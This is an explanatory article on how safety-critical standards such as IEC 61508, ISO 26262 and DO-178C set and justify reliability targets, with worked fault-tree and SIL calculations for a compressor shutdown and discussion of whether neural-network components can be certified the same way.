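# Reliability guarantees in safety-critical standards, and whether AI systems can obtain them the same way

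## What a reliability guarantee is and what the standards require

Aircraft, railway signals, cars and chemical plants contain equipment whose failure can kill people. Before such equipment enters service, its makers usually have to show a regulator or an independent assessor that it will fail rarely enough. They do this with a reliability guarantee, a justified claim that failures of a stated kind will not exceed a stated rate or probability under stated conditions. Separate standards govern this work in industrial plant (IEC 61508), railways (EN 50126 and its companions), cars (ISO 26262) and airborne software (DO-178C). These standards developed around hardware and conventional programs, which engineers design from written requirements. Developers now put neural networks into some of the same equipment, and specialists disagree about how far the guarantees can be extended to them.

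Guaranteeing a system's reliability requires a rational argument that its failures stay under some bound. The safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby make this point in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), where they welcome recent work that makes AI systems fail less often but argue that it does not amount to assurance. An assurance argument supports two judgments, as they explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). One is about the system, for example that it fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours. The other is about how confident the assessors are in that figure. If they are 95 percent confident, they expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

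### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

In a plant where a compressor pumps gas into a storage vessel, the vessel may burst if the pressure climbs too high. The plant therefore has a protection system, in which a sensor measures the pressure, a small controller compares the reading with a limit, and a switch cuts power to the motor if the reading exceeds that limit. A separate control system runs the compressor from day to day, and the protection system is needed only when the control system fails.

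Excessive pressure in the vessel is the hazard, a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. If damp corrodes the sensor and makes it read low, the corrosion is a fault. The controller then stores a pressure lower than the true one, and this wrong internal value is an error. If the true pressure passes the limit and the motor keeps running, the system has departed from its specified behaviour, which is a failure. Fault tolerance means keeping a fault from causing a failure, for instance by adding a second sensor and having the controller stop the motor when the two disagree.

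Bloomfield and Rushby use these definitions, which are standard among specialists in dependable systems but not everywhere. In aviation guidance, for example, an "error" is a human mistake, such as a wrong requirement or a slip in maintenance.

### How severity sets the target

Engineers state targets in two ways. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, which suits equipment that works continuously, such as a flight control computer. A probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed, which suits the compressor's shutdown.

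In both cases the target depends on how severe the failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the severity scale for large aircraft. Each severity class also determines a development assurance level (DAL), the level of rigour required of the people who build the system.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
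|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none set | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the FAA's qualitative requirement that a catastrophic condition be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the combined service life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, or 150 million to 1.5 billion hours. For an event to be unlikely to occur even once in 1.5 billion hours, its rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower.

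The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour originally came from accident rates. When British regulators drew up a safety standard for Concorde in the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which left 10⁻⁹ for each.

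The limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft type with a hundred conditions, each at that limit, would have about a hundred catastrophes in a billion hours. The FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed under them, together with other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. The most important of those other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

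How much risk is tolerable is partly a political matter, as cars show. American roads see a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a self-driving car ten times safer than a human driver would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept this. They cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with some 3,200 from all traffic. They consider a target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible, which would be similar to the target for airliners.

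IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the bands:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
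| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose the compressor's ordinary control lets the pressure pass the limit once every two years, and the owner will tolerate an unchecked overpressure once every 400 years. The shutdown may then fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which falls in SIL 2. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run a single function that reliable, while railway signalling depends on many such functions.

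Cars have a third scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The aviation and SIL scales can be roughly aligned by failure rate alone. The aviation limit for catastrophic conditions is the lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 range, while the limits for hazardous and major conditions are the highest rates in the SIL 3 and SIL 1 ranges, respectively. ISO 26262 contains no conversion from ASILs to SILs, though people often match ASIL D with SIL 3. According to the Wikipedia article *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, publications variously place ASIL D at DAL B, at DAL A or in between. Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues compared six standards in *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* and called their resulting equivalence classes tentative.

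The scales do not align because they grade different things. A SIL is assigned to one safety function according to how much risk that function has to remove. An ASIL depends on the severity of the harm, how often the driving situation arises and how well the driver could control it. A DAL grades the care that goes into development, so building software to DAL A does not give it a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A part certified on one scale therefore needs a new analysis before it can be used under another.

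### Random failures and systematic faults

The gap between rigour and rate goes back to the distinction all these standards make between random hardware failures and systematic faults. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance damage, such as when the compressor's sensor corrodes or a relay contact welds shut. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of similar parts. A systematic fault is a mistake in requirements, design or code that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. If a programmer entered the pressure limit in the wrong units, every controller of that model has the mistake from its first day, and replacing a worn part will not remove it.

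IEC 61508 treats random hardware failures and systematic faults separately. For random failures, engineers calculate a probability and check that it falls within the SIL band. For systematic faults, they follow rules about methods, tools, reviews and competence that grow stricter as the SIL rises. Lundteigen describes the aim as keeping the effect of these faults negligible. Aviation works in much the same way. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing to find design mistakes in simple systems, but complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively, so their developers rely on a disciplined process the FAA calls development assurance.

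The number in a traditional guarantee is therefore less firmly supported than it appears. The hardware part is calculated from data. For software, assessors reason that careful development leaves few or no faults, and that a system with few or no faults will seldom fail. Bloomfield and Rushby defend this inference, but they say that its first step provides confidence, not a measurement. That confidence depends on people being able to examine the design.

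### The eight steps of traditional safety engineering

That examination uses two kinds of model. A behavioural model describes what a system or part does for each input and state, and can be written as requirements, equations or a state diagram. An architectural model describes the parts, their connections and how a failure in one can spread to others. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process into eight steps. Their descriptions make it fairly easy to sort the steps by kind of model, though they do not do so themselves.

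| Step | What engineers do, with the compressor as the example | Models they use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the world around the system: the vessel, the gas, the operators, the ways sensors fail and how often | Behavioural |
| 2. System requirements | State what effect the system must have, not how: the pressure stays below the limit | Behavioural |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an operator who bypasses the shutdown during a test | Both |
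| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints, failure rates and layers of defence: stop the motor within half a second, fail on at most one demand in 200, survive any single fault | Both |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones: a sudden stop might send gas backwards through the compressor | Both |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work: its parts, their connections and what each part does | Both |
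| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it satisfies the safety requirements, by review, test or proof, or with a guard that checks outputs at run time and overrides unsafe ones | Both |
| 8. Assurance case | Set out the argument and evidence that all of this supports the safety claim | Draws on both |

The process is iterative. A designer who discovers a new hazard while writing the specification reports it to the people responsible for the requirements, who then validate the requirements again. Hazard analysis also has to cover more than broken parts, since many of the worst accidents come from unexpected interactions among components that all work as specified.

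Bloomfield and Rushby report that verification failures have not caused any modern aircraft accident, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, automated checks of the code, and testing. They trace the failures to requirements validation and the steps that feed it. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers of a flight control function called MCAS had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor.

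That record matters for AI because machine learning interferes with the strongest part of the process. According to the same source, machine learning makes specification and verification difficult. General-purpose models also make the first five steps difficult, because their developers do not know where customers will use them.

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function before passing them on. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this over many examples until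 the outputs are mostly right. The finished weights determine exactly what the network computes, but they are not a design description, because no engineer chose them to meet a requirement. A reviewer can find and check the line in the compressor's controller that compares the pressure with the limit, but a network trained to recognise dangerous pressure patterns consists of thousands or billions of numbers, with no indication of which ones serve which requirement or what the network will output for an input that nobody tried.

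Engineers call a part a learned component when developers fit its function to data instead of designing it from requirements. Its weights do not wear out, so its wrong outputs count as systematic faults unless they result from damage to the chip that runs it. The standards control systematic faults through the quality of the design process. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as ruling AI out of safety functions because the training data gives the specification only implicitly, nobody can review the network as they would review code, and the network may behave unpredictably where the training data was sparse.

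An earlier case gives reason to hesitate before treating this as final. In the 1980s many engineers objected to programmable controllers in safety systems on similar grounds. They argued that software was less transparent than hardwired relays, harder to verify, and could contain a fault that went unnoticed for years until a rare condition triggered it. The industry responded with methods for specifying, reviewing and testing programs, and published them as IEC 61508 in 1998. But those methods relied on written requirements and readable code, which a learned component lacks.

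When part of a system has no design that anyone can check, testing alone cannot make up for it, because showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take roughly a billion hours of failure-free operation. For each other kind of evidence behind a traditional guarantee, the question is how low a failure rate it can justify for such a system, and with how much confidence.

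## Calculating failure rates from a system's architecture

Engineers usually calculate, rather than measure, how often a whole safety system fails through wear or chance damage. They take the known failure rates of its parts and work out from the architecture which combinations of failed parts would disable the system. This lets them justify a figure such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for hardware that nobody has run for a billion hours. The method requires a model of the architecture and a failure rate for every part in it, including any learned component.

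### Failure modes, fault trees and Markov models

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. An engineer lists each part, each way it can fail, and what that failure would do to the system. In the compressor's protection system, a sensor that sticks at a high reading stops the motor for no reason, which costs production but hurts nobody. A sensor that sticks at a normal reading is dangerous, and nobody notices until the next test or the next overpressure. Suppose the analysis finds three failures of this dangerous and undetected kind, with these illustrative rates:

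| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Sticks at a normal reading | No high reading reaches the controller | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Controller | Output freezes at "run" | No command to stop | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Switch | Contacts weld shut | The motor keeps its power | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Any one of them disables the shutdown, so the rates add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it can miss harm that takes two failures to cause. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the unwanted outcome down to its causes. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) credits H. A. Watson of Bell Labs with introducing the technique in 1961, and *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaa and colleagues, 2023) lists the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies that require it. The engineer writes the outcome at the top, here "the pressure passes the limit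 and the motor keeps running", and asks what could directly cause it. The engineer then asks the same about each answer, until every branch ends in basic events, which are failures that need no further breakdown. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. If the events are rare and independent, their probabilities roughly add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate.

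Suppose the plant installs two complete shutdown channels, either of which can stop the motor. The tree then has an AND gate with a branch for each channel, and each branch has an OR gate over the three parts. The engineer uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of basic events that cause the outcome and include no unnecessary events. There are nine, each pairing a failed part in one channel with a failed part in the other, so no single failure in the tree can disable the shutdown. If the two channels shared a sensor, its failure would be a cut set by itself.

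A cause that can disable both channels at once goes on its own branch beside the AND gate. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) shows this layout for a sealed container, with one branch for a common cause of seal failure. The other branch requires a metal seal, a fused plug and at least two of three compression seals to fail separately.

Ordinary fault trees ignore the order of events. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes dynamic fault trees, which add gates for sequences and for spares that stand idle until needed. Engineers can also use a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the rate at which it moves between them. Suppose each of two redundant channels fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, diagnostics reveal every failure immediately, and a repair takes eight hours. The pair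 has three states, with two, one or no working channels. It leaves the first state at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, since either channel may fail. The chance that the other channel fails during the repair is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the pair is lost at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. In a standard Markov model, the next move depends only on the present state and not on how long the system has been in it, so the rates must be constant.

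### Generating the analyses from an architectural model

Hand-drawn trees go out of date whenever the design changes. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard from the engineering society SAE International, addresses this by describing a system's components, connections and processors in a form that software can analyse. Its error annex adds failure information to the same description. For each component, an engineer declares which errors can start there and how often, which incoming errors it passes on, and which it stops. For example, the compressor's sensor might produce the error "reading too low", which the controller turns into "no stop command". The engineer also declares which combinations of failed components count as a failure of the system.

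A tool can then build a fault tree by following the connections backwards from the system failure, and an FMEA table by following each fault forwards. If each component also has a small state machine with transition rates, the tool can combine these into a Markov model. When a designer moves both controllers onto one processor and updates the architecture model, the next fault tree shows that processor as a single point of failure.

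The tool only follows paths that somebody has declared. For a neural network, an engineer can declare the error "missed detection" and assign it a probability, but cannot tell from the weights which input disturbances will cause a miss. Both the probability and the conditions under which it holds have to come from outside the tool.

### The shutdown example in numbers

Suppose now that the compressor's channels have no diagnostics, and technicians test them once a year and repair any faults they find. The test interval τ is 8,760 hours, and each channel's rate λ of dangerous undetected failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour. At t hours after a test, the probability that a channel has failed unnoticed is about λt, which rises steadily from zero to 0.00876 by the next test. A demand can come at any time, so the channel's average probability of failure on demand is half the final value, λτ/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻³.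 That falls in SIL 2 and just meets the plant's limit of one failure in 200 demands.

With two independent channels, the probability that both have failed is (λt)², and its average over the year is (λτ)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring the one-channel average would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the test.

Real channels can fail together because they share damp air, production batches and technicians. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that affect both channels. If β is 10 percent, common-cause failures contribute βλτ/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, and independent failures contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 18 times what it would be if the channels were fully independent.

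Finally, suppose the plant adds a neural network that recognises dangerous pressure patterns, and neither channel acts unless the network raises the alarm. The network misses one demand in 1,000, a probability p of 10⁻³. A miss stops both channels from acting, so it connects directly to the top event of the fault tree through an OR gate.

| Arrangement | Formula | Average probability of failure on demand | SIL band |
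|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Two independent channels | (λτ)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| Two channels, β = 0.1 | ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| The same with a shared network | ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 + p | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |

These bands reflect the probability alone. IEC 61508 also has rules about redundancy and development that a system must satisfy to claim a SIL.

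The network accounts for more than two thirds of the final figure, so a third channel would not help much. Even perfect hardware would leave the total at 10⁻³, just outside SIL 3. More frequent testing would reduce the hardware terms, because technicians can replace faulty parts they find, such as a welded contact. It would not reduce the network's term, because testing does not change the network's weights. To get the system back into SIL 3, the network would have to miss no more than about 5 demands in 10,000. The example fits Bloomfield and Rushby's observation that current AI is unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure in the systems that use it.

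### What the calculation assumes

The accuracy of the calculation depends on three assumptions: that engineers know how each part can fail, that failure rates stay stable, and that parts fail independently or with a measured dependence. All three hold reasonably well for relays and sensors.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) makes the most optimistic case on failure modes. It accepts that machine learning has its own faults, such as a bad training set, but argues that existing FMEA methods still apply because these faults, like most software faults, all end in an incorrect output for some input. This is correct but incomplete. The engineer also needs to know which inputs fail, because a detector that misses harmless flutters is much safer than one that misses the fastest pressure rises. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*,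 trace this gap to the network's specification, which is usually a set of examples that defines the right answer only for those inputs.

Stable rates are a harder assumption to defend. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a network's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x with a wrong output

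The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and its operational profile. Suppose the compressor's network misses 1 in 10,000 pressure surges when the gas is dry and 1 in 50 when it is wet. If 5 percent of surges involve wet gas, the network misses about 1 in 900 overall. If a new supplier raises that share to 20 percent, it misses about 1 in 245, even though its weights are the same. Hardware failure rates also change with conditions, but engineers often have physical formulas for these changes, such as how heat speeds up wear. They have no general formula for how a network's error rate changes with new inputs.

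Giving each channel its own network would help only if the two networks rarely missed the same demand. If each missed one demand in 1,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss the same demand once in a million demands. But networks trained on the same data could easily share a weakness with wet gas, and experiments with separately written conventional programs have found more coincident failures than independence predicts. For hardware, engineers choose β using checklists and service data. A β for two networks would need its own measurements, and it could change with the operational profile, as the error rate does.

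### Charging the network's errors to the random-failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) proposed quantifying a neural network's errors, as the standards do for random hardware failures, instead of applying the rules for systematic faults. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the safety assessor TÜV Rheinland. They argue that machine learning is large-scale statistical curve-fitting, so its decisions have an error probability. Under their proposal, an assessor would determine the SIL in the usual way, treating the control system as a black box, and then allocate part of the permitted dangerous failures to the AI.

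They illustrate this with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number. The measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, and the system answers "right" whenever the number exceeds a boundary z. If calling a left object "right" is dangerous, the probability of a dangerous error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system has to learn m and σ from a sample, so its estimates may be off. Braband and Schäbe replace each with a pessimistic limit that has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough. With two such limits, the AI's total charge is α + 2γ.

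At SIL 1 the function may fail on one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of that, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the AI, and they divide the AI's half into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. If the estimates were exact, the boundary would have to lie 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. With a sample of 100 left objects, the pessimistic limits move it to about 2.6. At SIL 4, where the total allowed failure probability is 10⁻⁴, the same division would put the boundary more than four standard deviations above the mean even with perfect estimates. Hardly any sample has data there, so the result would depend almost entirely on the distribution being normal. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the true model is known. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a network that processes camera images.

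IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read this as close to a ban, as Lundteigen does. Braband and Schäbe take the warning to cover only systems that reconfigure themselves in response to a fault, because the standard's explanatory text describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults. In their view, a network with fixed weights that performs the function itself only has to be statistically predictable. The wording partly supports them, but Lundteigen's reasons for excluding AI also apply to a fixed network.

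The main objection to the proposal is that a network's errors are not random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) supports the standards' position that software should be assigned a SIL based on rigorous development, not measured failures. In contrast, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that ISO 26262 is too narrow for machine-learning models because it considers only systematic errors in software, whereas the paper regards these models as inherently stochastic.

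A network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so its errors are systematic. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors also occur with some frequency. The same is true of conventional software, but there assessors can rely on rigorous development instead of a failure rate. Rigorous development provides much weaker assurance for a network, so assessors are more tempted to use a failure rate, even though it is no easier to justify.

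Unlike wear in a relay, the compressor network's weakness with wet gas is repeatable and present in every copy. The detector may miss one demand in 1,000 on average across all plants, but at a plant whose gas is always wet, it misses one in 50, year after year.

In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) acknowledge that if a network makes a mistake during validation, it will repeat it when the same data recurs, and probably when similar data does. They ask whether anyone may put a system into service knowing that it responds wrongly to certain inputs. They tentatively answer that railways will probably have to tolerate some of these errors and the resulting hazard rate, under conditions that include representative data and an unchanging operating environment. They also think that tests or operating experience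 can support the hazard rate only at low SILs, and that higher SILs need a mathematical model of how the data arises. Their proposal therefore includes the network's errors in the calculation, but leaves open how to obtain the hazard rate at high SILs.

### Learned components in fault trees

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) fully calculates the failure rate of a detection module for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. It allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, the SIL 3 limit. The module has two channels with separate cameras. One uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The paper uses a fault tree to identify how the module could report a clear track when there is an obstacle, and a Markov model to calculate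 the probability of this happening.

From published results, they judged that both kinds of channel still miss at least 2 percent of obstacles, and they assumed 4 percent for each. Sensor and voter faults add little, so the module's probability of a miss is about 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. They assumed two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, which gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵). Either figure is hundreds of times over the limit. They then combined three such modules and had the train brake unless all three agree. A dangerous miss now requires all three to be wrong at once, so the rate falls to 0.0016³ × 2/24, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

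That rate is about 1/300 of the limit, but it depends almost entirely on the modules' misses being independent. If the three modules shared 1 percent of their misses, the shared misses alone would occur at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the modules could share no more than about one miss in 1,300.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for independence between the two channels of a module. An algorithm finds the pixels that mattered most to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test, a standard statistical check for association, is used to see whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain or restructure the network. This could expose channels that work in similar ways, but it is indirect evidence about shared errors. Both channels might miss a dark object against a dark track even if they rely on different pixels, and finding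 no association does not show that fewer than one miss in 1,300 is shared.

Regulation is also an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against software faults or imperfect learning. They conclude that the railway standards alone cannot support certification, and turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. A follow-up report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), returns to estimating the network's own error probability.

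Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the target to derive how reliable the network must be. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Failure of the warning counts as Minor because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the fault tree limits the network and its supporting software to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. Aviation engineers include only hardware failures as basic events in such trees, so Pai uses the definition of failure probability given above to justify including a network.

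The camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network fails to find it in seven or more images. If the network misses the sign in one image in ten and each image is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that the system misses the sign, which appears to be well within the target.

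Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are far from independent. The network may miss a faded or half-hidden sign in all 12. At the extreme, if the images always succeed or fail together, the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai responds that the formula only sets the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated image sequences. They must also describe the operating conditions carefully, because the error rate can drift if the inputs change. The per-image figure therefore doesn't establish the system's reliability. Someone still has to show directly that the system misses no more than two signs in 10,000, which is much easier for a Minor failure than for a catastrophic one.

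## Evidence from the design of conventional software

Aviation fault trees include hardware failures but not programming mistakes, so evidence that software will rarely fail has to come from elsewhere. A new program, unlike a relay, has no record of past failures from which to estimate a rate. Developers correct the faults they find, and nobody can say how often the conditions that trigger the remaining, unknown faults will arise. The standards therefore specify how rigorously the software must be developed rather than a failure rate for the finished program.

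### What the strictest levels require

The aviation standard DO-178C mainly sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) counts the objectives at each level of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how much of the code the tests must exercise.

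| Level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | 65 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | 57 | Every statement |
| D | 28 | No set share of the code |

DO-178C, which mostly adds supplements to the older text, has 71 objectives by Rushby's count, and many of them concern traceability. Developers must link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, those to the code, and all of them to tests. In the compressor's controller, "stop the motor within half a second of overpressure" might lead to "compare the reading with the limit every 50 milliseconds", then to a few lines of code and a test that times the response. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction to find requirements that no code implements, as well as code that serves no requirement and may do something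 nobody asked for.

For some objectives, the standard also requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. A programmer who misreads a requirement will probably repeat the mistake when writing the test.

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the industrial standard, sets similar requirements. CASS (2023), a checklist for its assessors, lists stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). At every level, each software safety requirement needs its own identifier and a link to a system requirement. Assessors using the checklist also look for requirements that developers have rewritten many times, since this suggests that nobody fully understands the problem. At SIL 3, the notation must have a precise meaning, and developers must verify that the requirements cover every case, for example by going through all the system's states. At SIL 4, they must specify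 the safety function with a formal method, using mathematical notation that permits proof.

Voting on the draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 closed on 13 November 2026. Genorma's catalogue entry for the draft, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, lists changes that include a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its software achieves. Systematic capability grades how well the development guarded against systematic faults.

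### A small example of structural coverage

Level A's coverage rule is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose the compressor's controller contains the decision "stop the motor if A or B", where A means that the pressure is over the limit and B means that the sensor's signal is invalid. Three tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | stop |
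| 2 | false | true | stop |
| 3 | false | false | run |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the decision by itself. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", tests 1 and 2 would both fail. A weaker pair of tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would produce both outcomes and test each condition as true and as false, but it would miss that mistake.

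A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference matters because some decisions in avionics code have many conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a survey of five aircraft units in which two expressions had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

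Developers have to derive the tests from the requirements, not from the code, and only then measure which code the tests reached. Any code the tests did not reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. Rushby notes that MC/DC therefore helps ensure detailed requirements as well as thorough testing. Tests written from vague requirements will not reach every branch of the code, so developers have to write requirements about as detailed as the code itself. But MC/DC cannot reveal a requirement that everybody forgot. If nobody thought of an invalid sensor signal, the code would have no condition B, and tests of A alone would give full coverage.

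### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Having so many objectives can obscure what they are meant to establish together. In 2015 the FAA convened a group to find a shorter statement, and the group produced three Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains them for products that need approval for use on aircraft, but they apply equally well to the compressor's shutdown.

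Intent means that the written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders want, including what the safety assessment and regulations require. Suppose the description requires the controller to stop the motor when the pressure passes the limit or the sensor's signal is invalid, but does not mention restarting. If the motor may restart by itself as soon as the pressure drops, it could injure a technician inspecting it. An assessor might notice the omission, and the developers would have to add a rule that only an operator can restart the motor.

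Correctness means the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions, normal and abnormal. The developers would use reviews and tests such as the three above. They would also have to show that the controller still meets its half-second deadline when hot, when its processor is busiest and after a dip in the power supply.

Innocuity requires developers to show that anything in the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect. The controller's supplier might have included a service routine that holds the output at "run" so that technicians can test the wiring. The shutdown doesn't need this routine, so the developers could remove it or prove that nothing can activate it in operation.

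Holloway notes that the scheme is not official guidance, and that its claim that the three properties are sufficient for approval is an assumption nobody has conclusively demonstrated. The working group tried to write general criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in them. So the group turned to explicit arguments, in which applicants explain why they believe a particular product has each property.

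### What a formal model adds

Tests check software only on the inputs tried, but a mathematical model of its behaviour allows engineers to prove it correct for all inputs. One of the largest early projects of this kind was Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Its builder, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method start with an abstract model of what the program must do and add detail in steps, until a tool can translate the last version into ordinary code.

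In such a model, a safety property is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. For example, an invariant might require that no two trains have permission to enter the same stretch of track. Engineers prove that the invariant holds at the start and that every operation preserves it. Each time they add detail to the model, they prove that the new version does nothing the previous version forbids. Together, these proofs show that the code-level model preserves the invariant for every possible sequence of inputs.

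*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes a project with about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada, and some 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved most of these automatically, and engineers guided the proofs of the rest. The team reported no faults in the proved code during later testing.

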